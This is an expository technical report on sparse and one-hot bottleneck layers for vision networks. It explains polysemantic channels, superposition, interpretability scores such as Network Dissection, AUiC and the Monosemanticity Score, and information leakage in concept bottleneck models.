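# Sparse and One-Hot Bottlenecks for Separating Concepts in the Channels of Vision Networks

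## Channels, concepts and bottleneck layers

A sparse bottleneck is a narrow layer that researchers insert into an image-recognition network to make its internal signals easier to read. Ordinary networks pass information between layers through hundreds or thousands of parallel channels, most of which respond to a mixture of things. A sparse bottleneck forces all the information through a few dozen channels, of which only one or a handful may be active at any point of the image. Each channel might then represent one concept, which is something a person can name and mark in a picture, such as a wheel, a leg, wood or a road. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, tested the idea on street scenes and in one case cut 4,096 channels to 20. Researchers study whether the channels match single concepts, how few channels a network can use before its accuracy drops, and why early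 layers behave differently from late ones.

### What a layer passes on

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of number grids and outputs another stack. For a colour photograph, the first stack has three grids, one each for red, green and blue. To compute one output grid, the layer slides a window of weights over the input, often three locations high and three wide, and as deep as the input stack. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and usually sets a negative result to zero (a ReLU). Each output grid is the activation map of one channel. A layer with 1,024 channels therefore describes each location with 1,024 numbers.

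A 1×1 convolution computes the output at each location from the channel values at that location alone. If **x** is the list of those values, the output is **y** = W**x** + **b**, with the same matrix W and constants **b** everywhere in the image. Going from 1,024 channels to 50 takes a matrix of 50 × 1,024 = 51,200 weights. Losch and colleagues built their bottleneck layers this way because it leaves the spatial grid intact. Their bottleneck layers have fewer channels than the layer before, and later layers receive only their output.

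A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It then alternates between exchanging information among the tokens and applying the same small network to each token separately. Each token corresponds to a location and each entry in its list to a channel, so *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) treats the two architectures alike.

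### Mixed channels

InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has a channel that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. An image synthesised to excite the channel contains whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the channel is not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes the channel as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic channel responds to one.

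One channel in a fairly late layer of this network detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no car channel and spreads the car signal over several channels that mainly detect dogs. This is a distributed representation, a code in which many channels together carry one concept. The activation of any one of these channels doesn't show whether the image contains a car or a dog, but a later layer can separate the two by taking a weighted sum over all of them.

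Mixing also makes the connections between channels hard to follow. Two channels with five meanings each are connected by a single weight, but *Zoom In* points out that this weight effectively represents 25 connections. Newer networks also have mixed channels. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a channel near the end of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflower. Bağcı and colleagues show a similarly mixed unit in the vision transformer DINOv2.

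### Two tasks and a score

In image classification, a network gives one label to a whole picture, and its accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly. In semantic segmentation, it labels every pixel. Losch and colleagues worked on segmentation with Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 2,975 training images, 500 validation images and 19 classes such as road, car and person.

The share of correct pixels is a poor score for segmentation. In a scene of 900 road pixels and 100 bicycle pixels, a network that labels every pixel as road is 90% correct but misses the bicycle. Researchers therefore use intersection over union (IoU). For each class, they divide the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in at least one of them. Road then scores 900/1,000 = 0.9 and bicycle scores 0. The average over classes, 0.45, is the segmentation mIoU (mean IoU).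 The word "segmentation" is needed because a score for matching channels to concepts is also abbreviated mIoU. Losch and colleagues used two networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet, which reached a segmentation mIoU of 77.6% and 79.6% without a bottleneck.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" causes confusion in this literature because it can describe three different properties. Activation sparsity means that few channels are active for a given image or location. Weight sparsity means that few connections between layers are non-zero. A layer may also be called sparse because it is narrow, meaning that it has few channels. A layer can have one of these properties without the others. For example, all the channels in a plain 50-channel bottleneck may be active everywhere, and a layer that has lost 95% of its weights may still have every channel active. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a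 layer's activations from a few active units, but they usually have far more units than the layer has channels.

The extreme of activation sparsity is a one-hot code, in which one channel is exactly 1 and all others are 0. Picking the channel with the highest score (the argmax) produces such a code, but training by gradients cannot work through that step, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the winner as it was and so gives no direction for improvement. Softmax is the usual smooth substitute. It turns scores a₁, …, a_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

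p_k = exp(a_k / T) / Σ_j exp(a_j / T)

The number T is the temperature, and lowering it exaggerates differences between scores. Entropy, H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, measures how evenly the output is spread. It is 0 for a one-hot code and, with three channels, at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10. For three channels with scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
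| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | ≈ 0 | 0.0005 |

How low the temperature T must be depends on the scores. If the first two channels have scores of 2.00 and 1.95, a temperature of 0.1 still gives a split of 62 to 38. A designer can lower the temperature during training (temperature annealing) or add the entropy to the training loss. Both methods push the outputs towards one-hot, though not equally well in practice.

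### Why narrowing alone may not help

Hesse and colleagues name two causes of polysemantic channels. A network's concepts may not align with its channels, and there may be more concepts than channels. A plain bottleneck solves neither problem, and it may make the shortage of channels worse.

Rotating a linear bottleneck's output can change how its channels align with concepts, but the network computes the same result if the next layer undoes the rotation. Suppose the bottleneck computes **y** = W**x** and the next layer begins by computing V**y**. Rotating **y** by any rotation matrix R and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes the weights to RW and VRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity, VRᵀRW**x** = VW**x**, and every later value in the network stays the same. If channel 1 carried wheels and channel 2 leaves, a 45-degree rotation gives one channel equal to 0.71 × (wheel − leaf) and another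 equal to 0.71 × (wheel + leaf), so both channels respond to both concepts.

Training compares networks only by their outputs, so it does not favor the version with one concept per channel. The common penalty on the squared size of the weights does not favor it either, because a rotation leaves that size unchanged. Rotations of 50 channels have 1,225 independent angles, so a network would end up with one concept per channel only by coincidence. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as lacking a privileged basis. Adding a ReLU to the channels creates one, because it acts on each channel separately and later layers generally can't undo a rotation made before it. This encourages concepts to line up with channels but does not guarantee it, as shown by the InceptionV1 channel that responds to both cats and cars.

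Losch and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on plain bottlenecks. They measured stability, which is close to 1 when a channel's match with its best concept hardly depends on the activation level that counts as "on". At a middle layer of PSPNet, the original channels scored 0.077 and those of a simple bottleneck scored 0.069. The original channels also scored higher at an early and a late layer. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that narrowing a layer by itself makes its channels match concepts more cleanly.

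### Three concepts in two channels

Because channels are in short supply, a network stores more features than it has channels by representing them as overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. A feature is roughly a concept in this report's sense, though it need not have a name. Superposition works when the features are rare.

Suppose that two channels have to carry three concepts, wheel, leaf and cloud, which seldom occur at the same location. Give each concept a direction in the plane of the two channels, with 120 degrees between any two: wheel (1, 0), leaf (−0.5, 0.87), cloud (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are present, their directions add. To read a concept back, the next layer multiplies the channel values by that concept's direction, sums, and applies a ReLU. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through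 the same geometry, which gives:

| Present | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Read back (wheel, leaf, cloud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Leaf | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cloud | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Wheel and leaf | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single concept is recovered exactly. A wheel alone also produces readings of −0.5 for leaf and cloud, but the ReLU sets them to zero. Two concepts together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together give the same readings as an empty location.

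The individual channels are hard for a person to interpret. Channel 1 goes up for wheels and down for both leaves and clouds. Channel 2 goes up for leaves, down for clouds and doesn't change for wheels. No rotation of the axes fixes this. For a channel to respond only to wheels, the leaf and cloud directions would both have to be perpendicular to its axis. In a plane, that would put them on the same line, but they are 120 degrees apart.

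The mixed code still has a lower expected error when concepts are rare. Suppose each concept is present with probability p, independently of the others. A network that gives wheel and leaf a channel each and always predicts that cloud is absent has an expected squared error of p. The mixed code makes errors only when concepts occur together, and its expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. At p = 0.05, that is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for the other network. The mixed code has the lower error whenever p is below about 0.46.

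Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

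In another experiment they put a ReLU on the hidden layer itself, as in most convolutional networks, with ten features and five channels. When features were present more than about half the time, each got its own channel until the channels ran out. When features were somewhat less frequent, the three most important ones each kept a channel, while the next three shared two channels in a kind of binary code. So a privileged basis does not rule out mixing, and the same layer can have both clean and mixed channels. These are toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

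If it does carry over, a narrower layer should mix concepts more. Shi and colleagues show that for d directions of length 1 in m channels, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least d(d − m)/m. With 100 concepts, cutting the layer from 50 channels to 20 raises this minimum from 100 to 400. The bound applies only if the network keeps all 100 concepts, and the network may drop those that the task does not need. A late layer that has to tell 19 street classes apart may need few.

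### What a one-hot constraint changes

Rotating a one-hot vector generally gives a vector that is no longer one-hot. The channels can still be renumbered, but that doesn't make them harder to interpret. One-hot coding also rules out placing three concepts 120 degrees apart in two channels, since that requires both channels to take graded values at once. Two one-hot channels have only two possible states, so wheel, leaf and cloud need three channels, or four if the code must also represent "none of these".

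The drawback of a one-hot bottleneck is that channels can no longer combine. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes superposition from composition, in which independent features are active together, and illustrates the difference with coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a compositional code needs eight channels, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time, while a one-hot code needs sixteen, one for every pair. The one-hot code has no channel for "red", so what later layers learn about red squares does not automatically carry over to red circles. Such combinations are common in real images. For example, a spot on a tyre is wheel, rubber and part of a car at once. Fifty one-hot channels can distinguish 50 cases at a location, or 5.6 bits. Using several one-hot groups side by side restores some of the ability to combine channels, since two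 groups of ten can take 100 joint states.

A one-hot constraint does not determine what each channel represents, but it makes the task harder for the network when unrelated concepts share a channel. In a distributed code, cats and cars can share a channel because other channels tell them apart. In a one-hot code, only one channel is active at each location, so if cats and cars share it, the network can tell them apart only from the surroundings. Training therefore favors separating concepts that the task requires the network to distinguish, but not others. For example, a network that labels street scenes might use one vegetation channel for both leaves and twigs, and several channels for road. The resulting groups may not match the concepts people would mark, so Losch and colleagues devised a score, the AUiC, to measure how well they do.

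## How to measure whether a channel stands for one concept

The AUiC (Area Under inspectability Curve) builds on *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which compared each channel's activation map with regions that people had marked in images and named the channel after the concept it overlapped most. Both methods need images with labeled pixels. Other researchers collect the images that activate a channel and have a second network, a language model or a person judge whether the images have something in common.

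### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues merged five collections of labelled images into one, Broden, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and eleven colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black. They then scored each channel as if it were a segmentation network for a single concept:

1. Run the network on all the images and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed.
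2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold.
3. For each concept, compute the IoU of the marked and the labelled pixels, over all images together that have a label of the same category, such as texture.
4. Keep the concept with the highest IoU, and accept the channel as a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The score of a layer is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

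The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since a channel and a concept that each cover 100 pixels need to share only eight. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The fixed threshold, however, makes large concepts harder to detect. A channel that marks 0.5% of the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept that covers more than an eighth of them, even if every marked pixel lies inside the concept. Road can easily cover that much of a street scene.

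To check the names that Network Dissection gives to channels, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image patches that most activated each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They included only channels for which people had already agreed with a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the Network Dissection names. In the first layer, they accepted 82% and 37%, because Broden's colour and texture labels fit only a minority of the simple patterns there. A channel gets a poor score if its concept is missing from the label set, even if it responds only to that concept.

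Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This count therefore measures how well concepts line up with individual channels, which accuracy cannot measure because the next layer can undo a rotation.

Bau and colleagues' method is a weaker test of whether a channel has only one meaning, because a channel can pass the cut-off for several concepts and the method keeps only the best match. The InceptionV1 channel that responds to both cats and cars could count as a good cat detector.

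### Matching mIoU

When Losch and colleagues applied Network Dissection to one-hot channels with its default settings, it found a concept for only 4 of 25 channels in one of their bottlenecks. Network Dissection sets a threshold for each channel to mark the top 0.5% of its activations. If a one-hot channel is 1 at more than 0.5% of locations, the threshold is 1, so no activation exceeds it and no pixels are marked.

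Losch and colleagues therefore look for the best threshold for each pair of channel and concept. They also changed the score. Let M be the set of pixels where the channel exceeds the threshold, L the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and M̄ and L̄ all the remaining pixels. Then

matching mIoU = ½ · ( |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L| + |M̄ ∩ L̄| / |M̄ ∪ L̄| )

The first term is the ordinary IoU, and the second is the IoU of the two complements. Both terms sum pixel counts over all images before dividing, so firing in images without the concept also lowers a channel's score. Each channel receives the concept with the highest matching mIoU, and several channels may receive the same concept. Of the 25 one-hot channels, 20 received a concept.

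Suppose a concept covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, and a channel fires on 120 pixels, 80 of which belong to the concept. Together they cover 140 pixels, so the IoU is 80/140 = 0.571. Both are absent from 9,860 pixels and at least one is absent from 9,920, so the IoU for the complement is 9,860/9,920 = 0.994. The matching mIoU is the average of the two, about 0.78. A channel that never fires scores 0 on the concept and 9,900/10,000 = 0.99 on the complement, so its matching mIoU is 0.495.

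The second term matters most for large concepts. Suppose a channel fires on 500 of the images' 10,000 pixels, including 30 of the 50 hair pixels and 160 of the 2,000 painted pixels. The plain IoU is 0.058 for hair and 0.068 for paint, so the channel would be labeled "painted", although it misses 92% of the paint. Matching mIoU is 0.50 for hair and 0.42 for paint, because the missed paint pixels lower the complement's score.

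Losch and colleagues had channels on which to test this, since they had trained some on known concepts. These are the two best names for four of those channels under each score:

| Trained on | Best names by IoU | Best names by matching mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | torso (0.07), painted (0.06) | person (0.57), hair (0.55) |
| Lamp shade | painted (0.07), brown (0.06) | shade (0.58), lamp (0.53) |
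| Foot | torso (0.07), black (0.05) | person (0.53), foot (0.53) |
| Wood | brown (0.07), painted (0.07) | wood (0.53), floor (0.52) |

The names on the right are clearly better, but the matches are weak, since a channel that never fires already scores almost 0.5 on a small concept. The table also does not show how much the complement alone improves the names, because the IoU column must use different thresholds or a different way of averaging. The hair channel scores 0.57 on "person", and the complement can contribute at most 1 to the sum, so the channel's plain IoU with "person" must be at least about 0.14. If both columns were computed the same way, the IoU column would therefore have ranked "person" above "torso", which scored 0.07.

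### From matching mIoU to AUiC

To score a whole layer, one could count the channels whose matching mIoU exceeds some cut-off, but the choice of cut-off would be arbitrary. Losch and colleagues average over all cut-offs ξ from 0.5 to 1. If m_k is the matching mIoU of channel k with its best concept, and the layer has K channels, then

AUiC = (2/K) · ∫ (number of channels with m_k ≥ ξ) dξ, for ξ from 0.5 to 1

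A channel with m_k = 0.78 counts at every cut-off between 0.5 and 0.78, so it adds 0.28 to the integral. A channel below 0.5 adds nothing. The integral is therefore a simple average over channels:

AUiC = (1/K) · Σ_k 2 · max(0, m_k − 0.5)

The channel in the example above contributes 2 × (0.783 − 0.5), or about 0.57, and the channel that never fires contributes 0. In a layer of four channels with matching mIoUs of 0.783, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.495, the contributions are 0.57, 0.20, 0.04 and 0, so the AUiC is 0.20.

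The lower limit of 0.5 makes sense because a channel that fires independently of a concept can't exceed it. If the concept covers a share p of the pixels, the channel's expected overlap limits the first IoU to at most p and the second to at most 1 − p, so their average is at most 0.5. For small concepts, a channel's contribution is close to its plain IoU (0.565 and 0.571 in the example). An AUiC of 0.2 on small parts therefore corresponds roughly to an average IoU of 0.2, which is far from a clean outline of the concept.

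An AUiC of 0.2 can come from a layer where one channel in five matches a concept perfectly or from one where every channel matches poorly. The AUiC also doesn't account for repetition, so fifty channels that all detect road would score as well as fifty that detect different things. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) later proposed measures that, like Network Dissection, count different concepts and, like the AUiC, don't depend on a single cut-off.

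The result also depends on the label set. Losch and colleagues used three label sets: the 19 Cityscapes classes, 729 concepts from Broden, and 40 parts, such as wheels, windows and legs, which they marked themselves in 100 Cityscapes images. The set of parts has no label for eyes or ears, so channels trained on eyes or ears were named "head". A channel that detects the whole vegetation class can score well on the Cityscapes classes but badly on the parts, because the parts include shrubs and tree crowns as separate concepts.

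### Stability

Choosing the best threshold can hide a channel's second meaning. For example, a channel might have an activation of 1 on wheels, 0.3 on leaves and 0 elsewhere. Any threshold from 0.3 up to just below 1 marks exactly the wheels, so the channel has a matching mIoU of 1, even though later layers also receive its response to leaves.

Losch and colleagues therefore define a stability score. They keep the concept that each channel received and average its matching mIoU over all thresholds θ:

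Λ_k = ∫ m_k(θ) dθ

For this to be an average, the thresholds must span a range of length 1, for example because the activations run from 0 to 1. They then calculate the AUiC with Λ_k in place of m_k and divide by the ordinary AUiC:

S = Σ_k max(0, Λ_k − 0.5) / Σ_k max(0, m_k − 0.5)

If wheels and leaves each cover 100 of 10,000 pixels, thresholds below 0.3 mark both and give a matching mIoU of 0.745, while higher thresholds give 1. The average over all thresholds is 0.3 × 0.745 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.92, and the stability is 0.85.

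A channel can have low stability even if it responds to only one concept. Suppose a channel responds only to wheels, but its activations on wheel pixels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the threshold rises, fewer wheel pixels are marked, and the stability is only about 0.5. In a one-hot channel, all thresholds between 0 and 1 mark the same pixels, so stability is close to 1 by construction, whether the channel matches its concept well or badly. High stability in a one-hot bottleneck is therefore not separate evidence that each channel represents a single concept.

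### Comparing the images that activate a channel

Pixel labels are expensive, and nobody can label every concept a network might use. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a Monosemanticity Score that needs no pixel labels. The score is based on the idea that a unit (a channel or one entry in the output of another kind of layer) with one meaning should respond to images that resemble each other.

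A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers. The similarity s_nm of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The researchers rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and give each pair of images the weight r_nm = a_n · a_m, the product of its two activations. The score is the weighted average similarity:

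MS = Σ r_nm s_nm / Σ r_nm, over all pairs of different images

Suppose a unit has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photos of parrots and 0.1 on a photo of a ruler. The parrot photos have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.05 to the ruler photo, so the unit's score is 0.74. If its activation on the ruler were also 1, the score would drop to 0.31. The paper describes the score as a weighted average, but its printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. The printed formula would also give a score near 0 to a unit that responds to only a few images, however alike they are, while the reported scores go up to 1.

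In a test with 71 people and 1,000 questions, participants saw two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single concept. The score differences between the two sets were spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and participants agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% for differences below 0.1 to over 93% for the largest differences, so a small difference in score is weak evidence that one unit is more focused than another.

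The score also depends on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) compared three encoders in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The average similarity between images was 0.07 with DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.52 with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Monosemanticity Scores followed the same order, so scores from different encoders are not comparable. Even with a fixed encoder, a unit that responds to red things of all kinds may score badly if the encoder represents objects more strongly than colours. And because the score uses one activation per image, it does not show whether a unit responds to a car's wheel or to the rest of the car.

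Filus and Pokuciński propose a measure that needs no separate encoder. For each pair of images that activate a unit, they divide the number of units active on both images by the number active on at least one, then average the results. This measure suits wide sparse autoencoders, where many units can be active for one image. It would be useless for single locations in a one-hot bottleneck, because any two locations that activate the same channel have the same set of active channels. Every channel in use would therefore get a perfect score.

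### Describing the images in words

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, use language to judge how many meanings a channel has. For each channel, they collect 15 image patches and have GPT-4o describe every patch with three short terms, such as "shark", "water" or "blue". A smaller language model merges terms that mean the same. If p_i is the share of term i among all the terms and P is the number of different terms, the concept polysemanticity entropy is

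CPE = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln P

The measure is 1 if all terms are equally common, and lower if a few terms dominate. In 300 comparisons between two channels, it matched people's judgments of which had more meanings 75% of the time.

The lowest possible score is above 0, however, because Yu and colleagues add dummy terms to any channel with fewer than 15 different terms, to bring the total to 15. Each dummy term counts once. If GPT-4o describes all 15 patches of a wheel channel as "round", "black" and "rubber", the channel gets 12 dummy terms and a score of 0.70, which would make it look fairly polysemantic. The channels that Yu and colleagues measured scored between about 0.5 and 1.

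Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench* that all five networks they tested were highly polysemantic by the entropy measure, including two whose units people had found clean in earlier studies. They point out that one phrase can cover things that look quite different, and that the result depends on how the relevant region is cut out of each image. Their alternative, the Visual Polysemanticity Score, represents the regions with DINOv2, sorts them into two to six clusters, and counts a unit as polysemantic if the clusters are clearly separate. In a user study, both measures showed statistically significant agreement with human judgments, and the new score agreed somewhat more. The new score avoids language but still relies on an encoder.

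### Testing people on single units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people can predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then picked which of two further images activates it more. Across 767 units in nine networks, they chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

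In this first version of the test, the two images to choose between came from the very top and bottom of the unit's range. When the researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activations, people did much worse. Units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the second. Seeing a unit's strongest responses therefore helps people understand only a small part of what it does. This is also a problem for the entropy and the Visual Polysemanticity Score, which use only 15 images per unit. The Monosemanticity Score includes all images, but a pair of images that each have an activation of 0.1 gets a weight of just 0.01.

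A unit can also be predictable without having a single meaning. If the nine example images show both cats and cars, a participant can correctly pick a new image of either.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore developed an automatic score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The score correlates well with the human results, and a new experiment with people confirmed its predictions.

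In the 2023 data, Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between how sparse a unit's activations were and how easy the unit was to understand. They had expected that sparser units might be easier to understand because they respond to something more specific. However, they studied ordinary networks, in which nothing during training forced the units to be sparse.

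## Bottleneck channels trained on named concepts

The most direct way to get one concept per channel is to train each channel on labelled examples of its concept. Losch and colleagues built a supervised bottleneck this way, along with a one-hot version that needs no concept labels. They wanted both versions to use few channels, represent one concept per channel, and lose little accuracy. Because the supervised version's concepts are known in advance, it provides a standard for judging methods that find concepts without labels.

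### Building the bottleneck

Both host networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet, start with ResNet-101, a convolutional network whose layers form a sequence of stages. PSPNet then pools the features over regions of different sizes, which adds context from the wider scene and produces a layer of 4,096 channels. MS-OCRNet combines several image scales with information about surrounding objects. Losch and colleagues trained both networks only on the finely labelled Cityscapes images. Their MS-OCRNet scored 79.6%. The best published score for MS-OCRNet is much higher, 85.1%, because its developers also used other images.

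The concepts come from Broden+, a collection of images with pixel labels for 351 object parts and 26 materials. Losch and colleagues picked 70 of these 377 by hand as relevant to street scenes. Eleven are materials, such as brick, glass, rubber and skin. The other 59 are parts, including 14 parts of people, nine of cars and only one of roads (the crosswalk). Losch and colleagues left out whole objects because a "car" channel would just move the segmentation task to an earlier layer, as they explained in an earlier version of the work, *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2019). Some of the part concepts still depend on the whole object, however, because Broden+ labels each wheel as part of a particular kind of object. The 70 concepts therefore include six different wheels, for cars, vans, trucks, buses, bicycles and motorcycles, and a channel that separates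 car wheels from bus wheels has to recognise the vehicle too.

The bottleneck consists of two parallel 1×1 convolutions, one with 11 outputs for materials and one with 59 for parts. Materials and parts need separate layers because a pixel can be both rubber and wheel, but the training loss allows only one correct label per pixel in each layer. Losch and colleagues concatenated the two outputs and replaced the first convolution of the next stage with one that accepts the resulting 70 channels.

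Losch and colleagues first trained only the bottleneck, for five passes through Broden+. They then froze the bottleneck and everything before it, and trained the later layers on Cityscapes street scenes for 60 passes. This second phase could therefore change how the later layers use the 70 channels, but not what the channels compute.

### Accuracy and alignment

At the middle layer of PSPNet, the bottleneck cut 1,024 channels to 70, and the segmentation mIoU fell from 77.6% to 77.4%. Across all placements tried in the two networks, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points. Losch (2024) repeated the middle-layer experiment with smaller training batches in the dissertation *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations* (defended in 2025), and PSPNet scored 76.2% both with and without the bottleneck. In preliminary tests, however, inserting several supervised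 bottlenecks into one network reduced its performance substantially.

The number of concepts has a larger effect. In 2019, Losch and colleagues placed bottlenecks of different sizes late in PSPNet, after the pooling step, with these results:

| Number of concepts | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|
| 6 | 26.0% |
| 36 | 65.1% |
| 70 | 72.8% |
| 162 | 76.0% |
| 377 | 76.4% |
| No bottleneck | 76.2% |

The channels also match concepts better than those of the original networks. On the Broden concepts, the AUiC in late layers rose from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2, where 1 is perfect alignment. This is a modest result for channels trained on these concepts, especially since Broden takes its part and material labels from the same sources as Broden+. The four channels discussed earlier, trained on hair, lamp shades, feet and wood, contribute only 0.06 to 0.16 each, even when each is scored on the concept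 it matches best. A likely reason is that each channel is a weighted sum of existing channels, so it can only pick out concepts that the network already represents in a way such a sum can separate.

### Whether the names describe what the channels carry

If later layers relied on the named concepts, street-related concepts should work much better than unrelated ones. Losch and colleagues tested this on the late layer of PSPNet with sets of 6 to 86 concepts. They chose the relevant sets by hand and drew the irrelevant ones at random from the remaining Broden+ concepts, which include parts of furniture and household appliances. Relevant sets gave higher accuracy than irrelevant ones when the sets were small, but with 86 concepts the difference was negligible.

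They measured pixel accuracy here, a lenient score on which even the six-concept bottleneck reached 82.1%. But the results in the table above point in the same direction. Increasing the number of concepts from 70 to 162 restored animal parts, among others, and raised the segmentation mIoU by 3.2 points, although the 19 Cityscapes classes hardly require animals. Losch and colleagues conjecture that the difference disappears once the set contains more concepts than the task needs. Their conjecture explains why adding relevant concepts stops helping, but it doesn't explain why irrelevant concepts do so well.

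The bottleneck passes on raw scores, which can be any positive or negative number. In a second experiment, Losch and colleagues trained a version with a softmax on the outputs, and the segmentation mIoU fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. Softmax keeps the order of the concepts at each location and mainly removes the size of their scores. For example, scores of 4, 1, −1 and −3 for four parts become 0.946, 0.047, 0.006 and 0.001. The gap of two between the last two scores shrinks to 0.005, and adding 10 to all four scores would not change the softmax outputs.

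These results suggest that the real-valued outputs carry more information than whether the named concepts are present. A channel trained on table legs still produces a score at every location in a street scene, and this score depends on what the original 4,096 channels represent there. The 86 scores give later layers 86 different mixtures of the original channels, and these layers can learn that a certain pattern of scores means "road", whether the channels were trained on wheels or table legs.

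The list of classes supports this reading. In his dissertation, Losch found related concepts among the 70 for only 11 of the 19 classes. The other eight include traffic signs, poles and fences. A network that labelled the 11 classes perfectly and missed the other eight entirely would have an mIoU of 11/19, or 57.9%. The late bottleneck reached 74.7%, so the eight classes must have had an average IoU of at least about 40%. Some of this could come from legitimate combinations of concepts, such as recognising a rider from parts of a person and a bicycle, but it is harder to see which of the 70 concepts would identify a traffic sign.

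The drop of 31.7 points with softmax does not measure how much additional information the raw scores contain, because it has other possible explanations. Softmax forces the 59 part channels to add up to 1 even where none of the parts is present, as on most of the road. Later layers may also learn less well from inputs that are nearly all close to zero.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Research on image classification has studied the same problem under the name of leakage. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, had a network predict concepts from an image and then predict the label from those concepts alone. On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, they used 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They compared three ways to train the two parts of the model:

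- In an independent bottleneck, the label predictor learns from the true yes/no concepts. It misidentified 24.0% of the birds.
- In a sequential bottleneck, the concept predictor is trained first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores. The error was 24.3%.
- In a joint bottleneck, both parts learn together, so the task can alter the concept scores. The error was 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

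The supervised bottleneck for street scenes is sequential. In both the sequential and joint versions, the label predictor takes real-valued scores as input, as do the later layers of PSPNet.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an extreme example of such scores carrying information beyond the named concepts. A model has to tell odd from even digits using the concepts "4" and "5", but the dataset contains no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are always absent, so correct yes/no values would be useless. The scores still vary with the digit's shape, and a label predictor can use this variation to tell odd from even.

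Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage through mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the label, the concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

A furniture part that never occurs in street scenes has the same true concept value in every street image, so I(C; Y) = 0. By this definition, any information its channel carries about the street classes is leakage. The good results with 86 irrelevant concepts are hard to explain without leakage.

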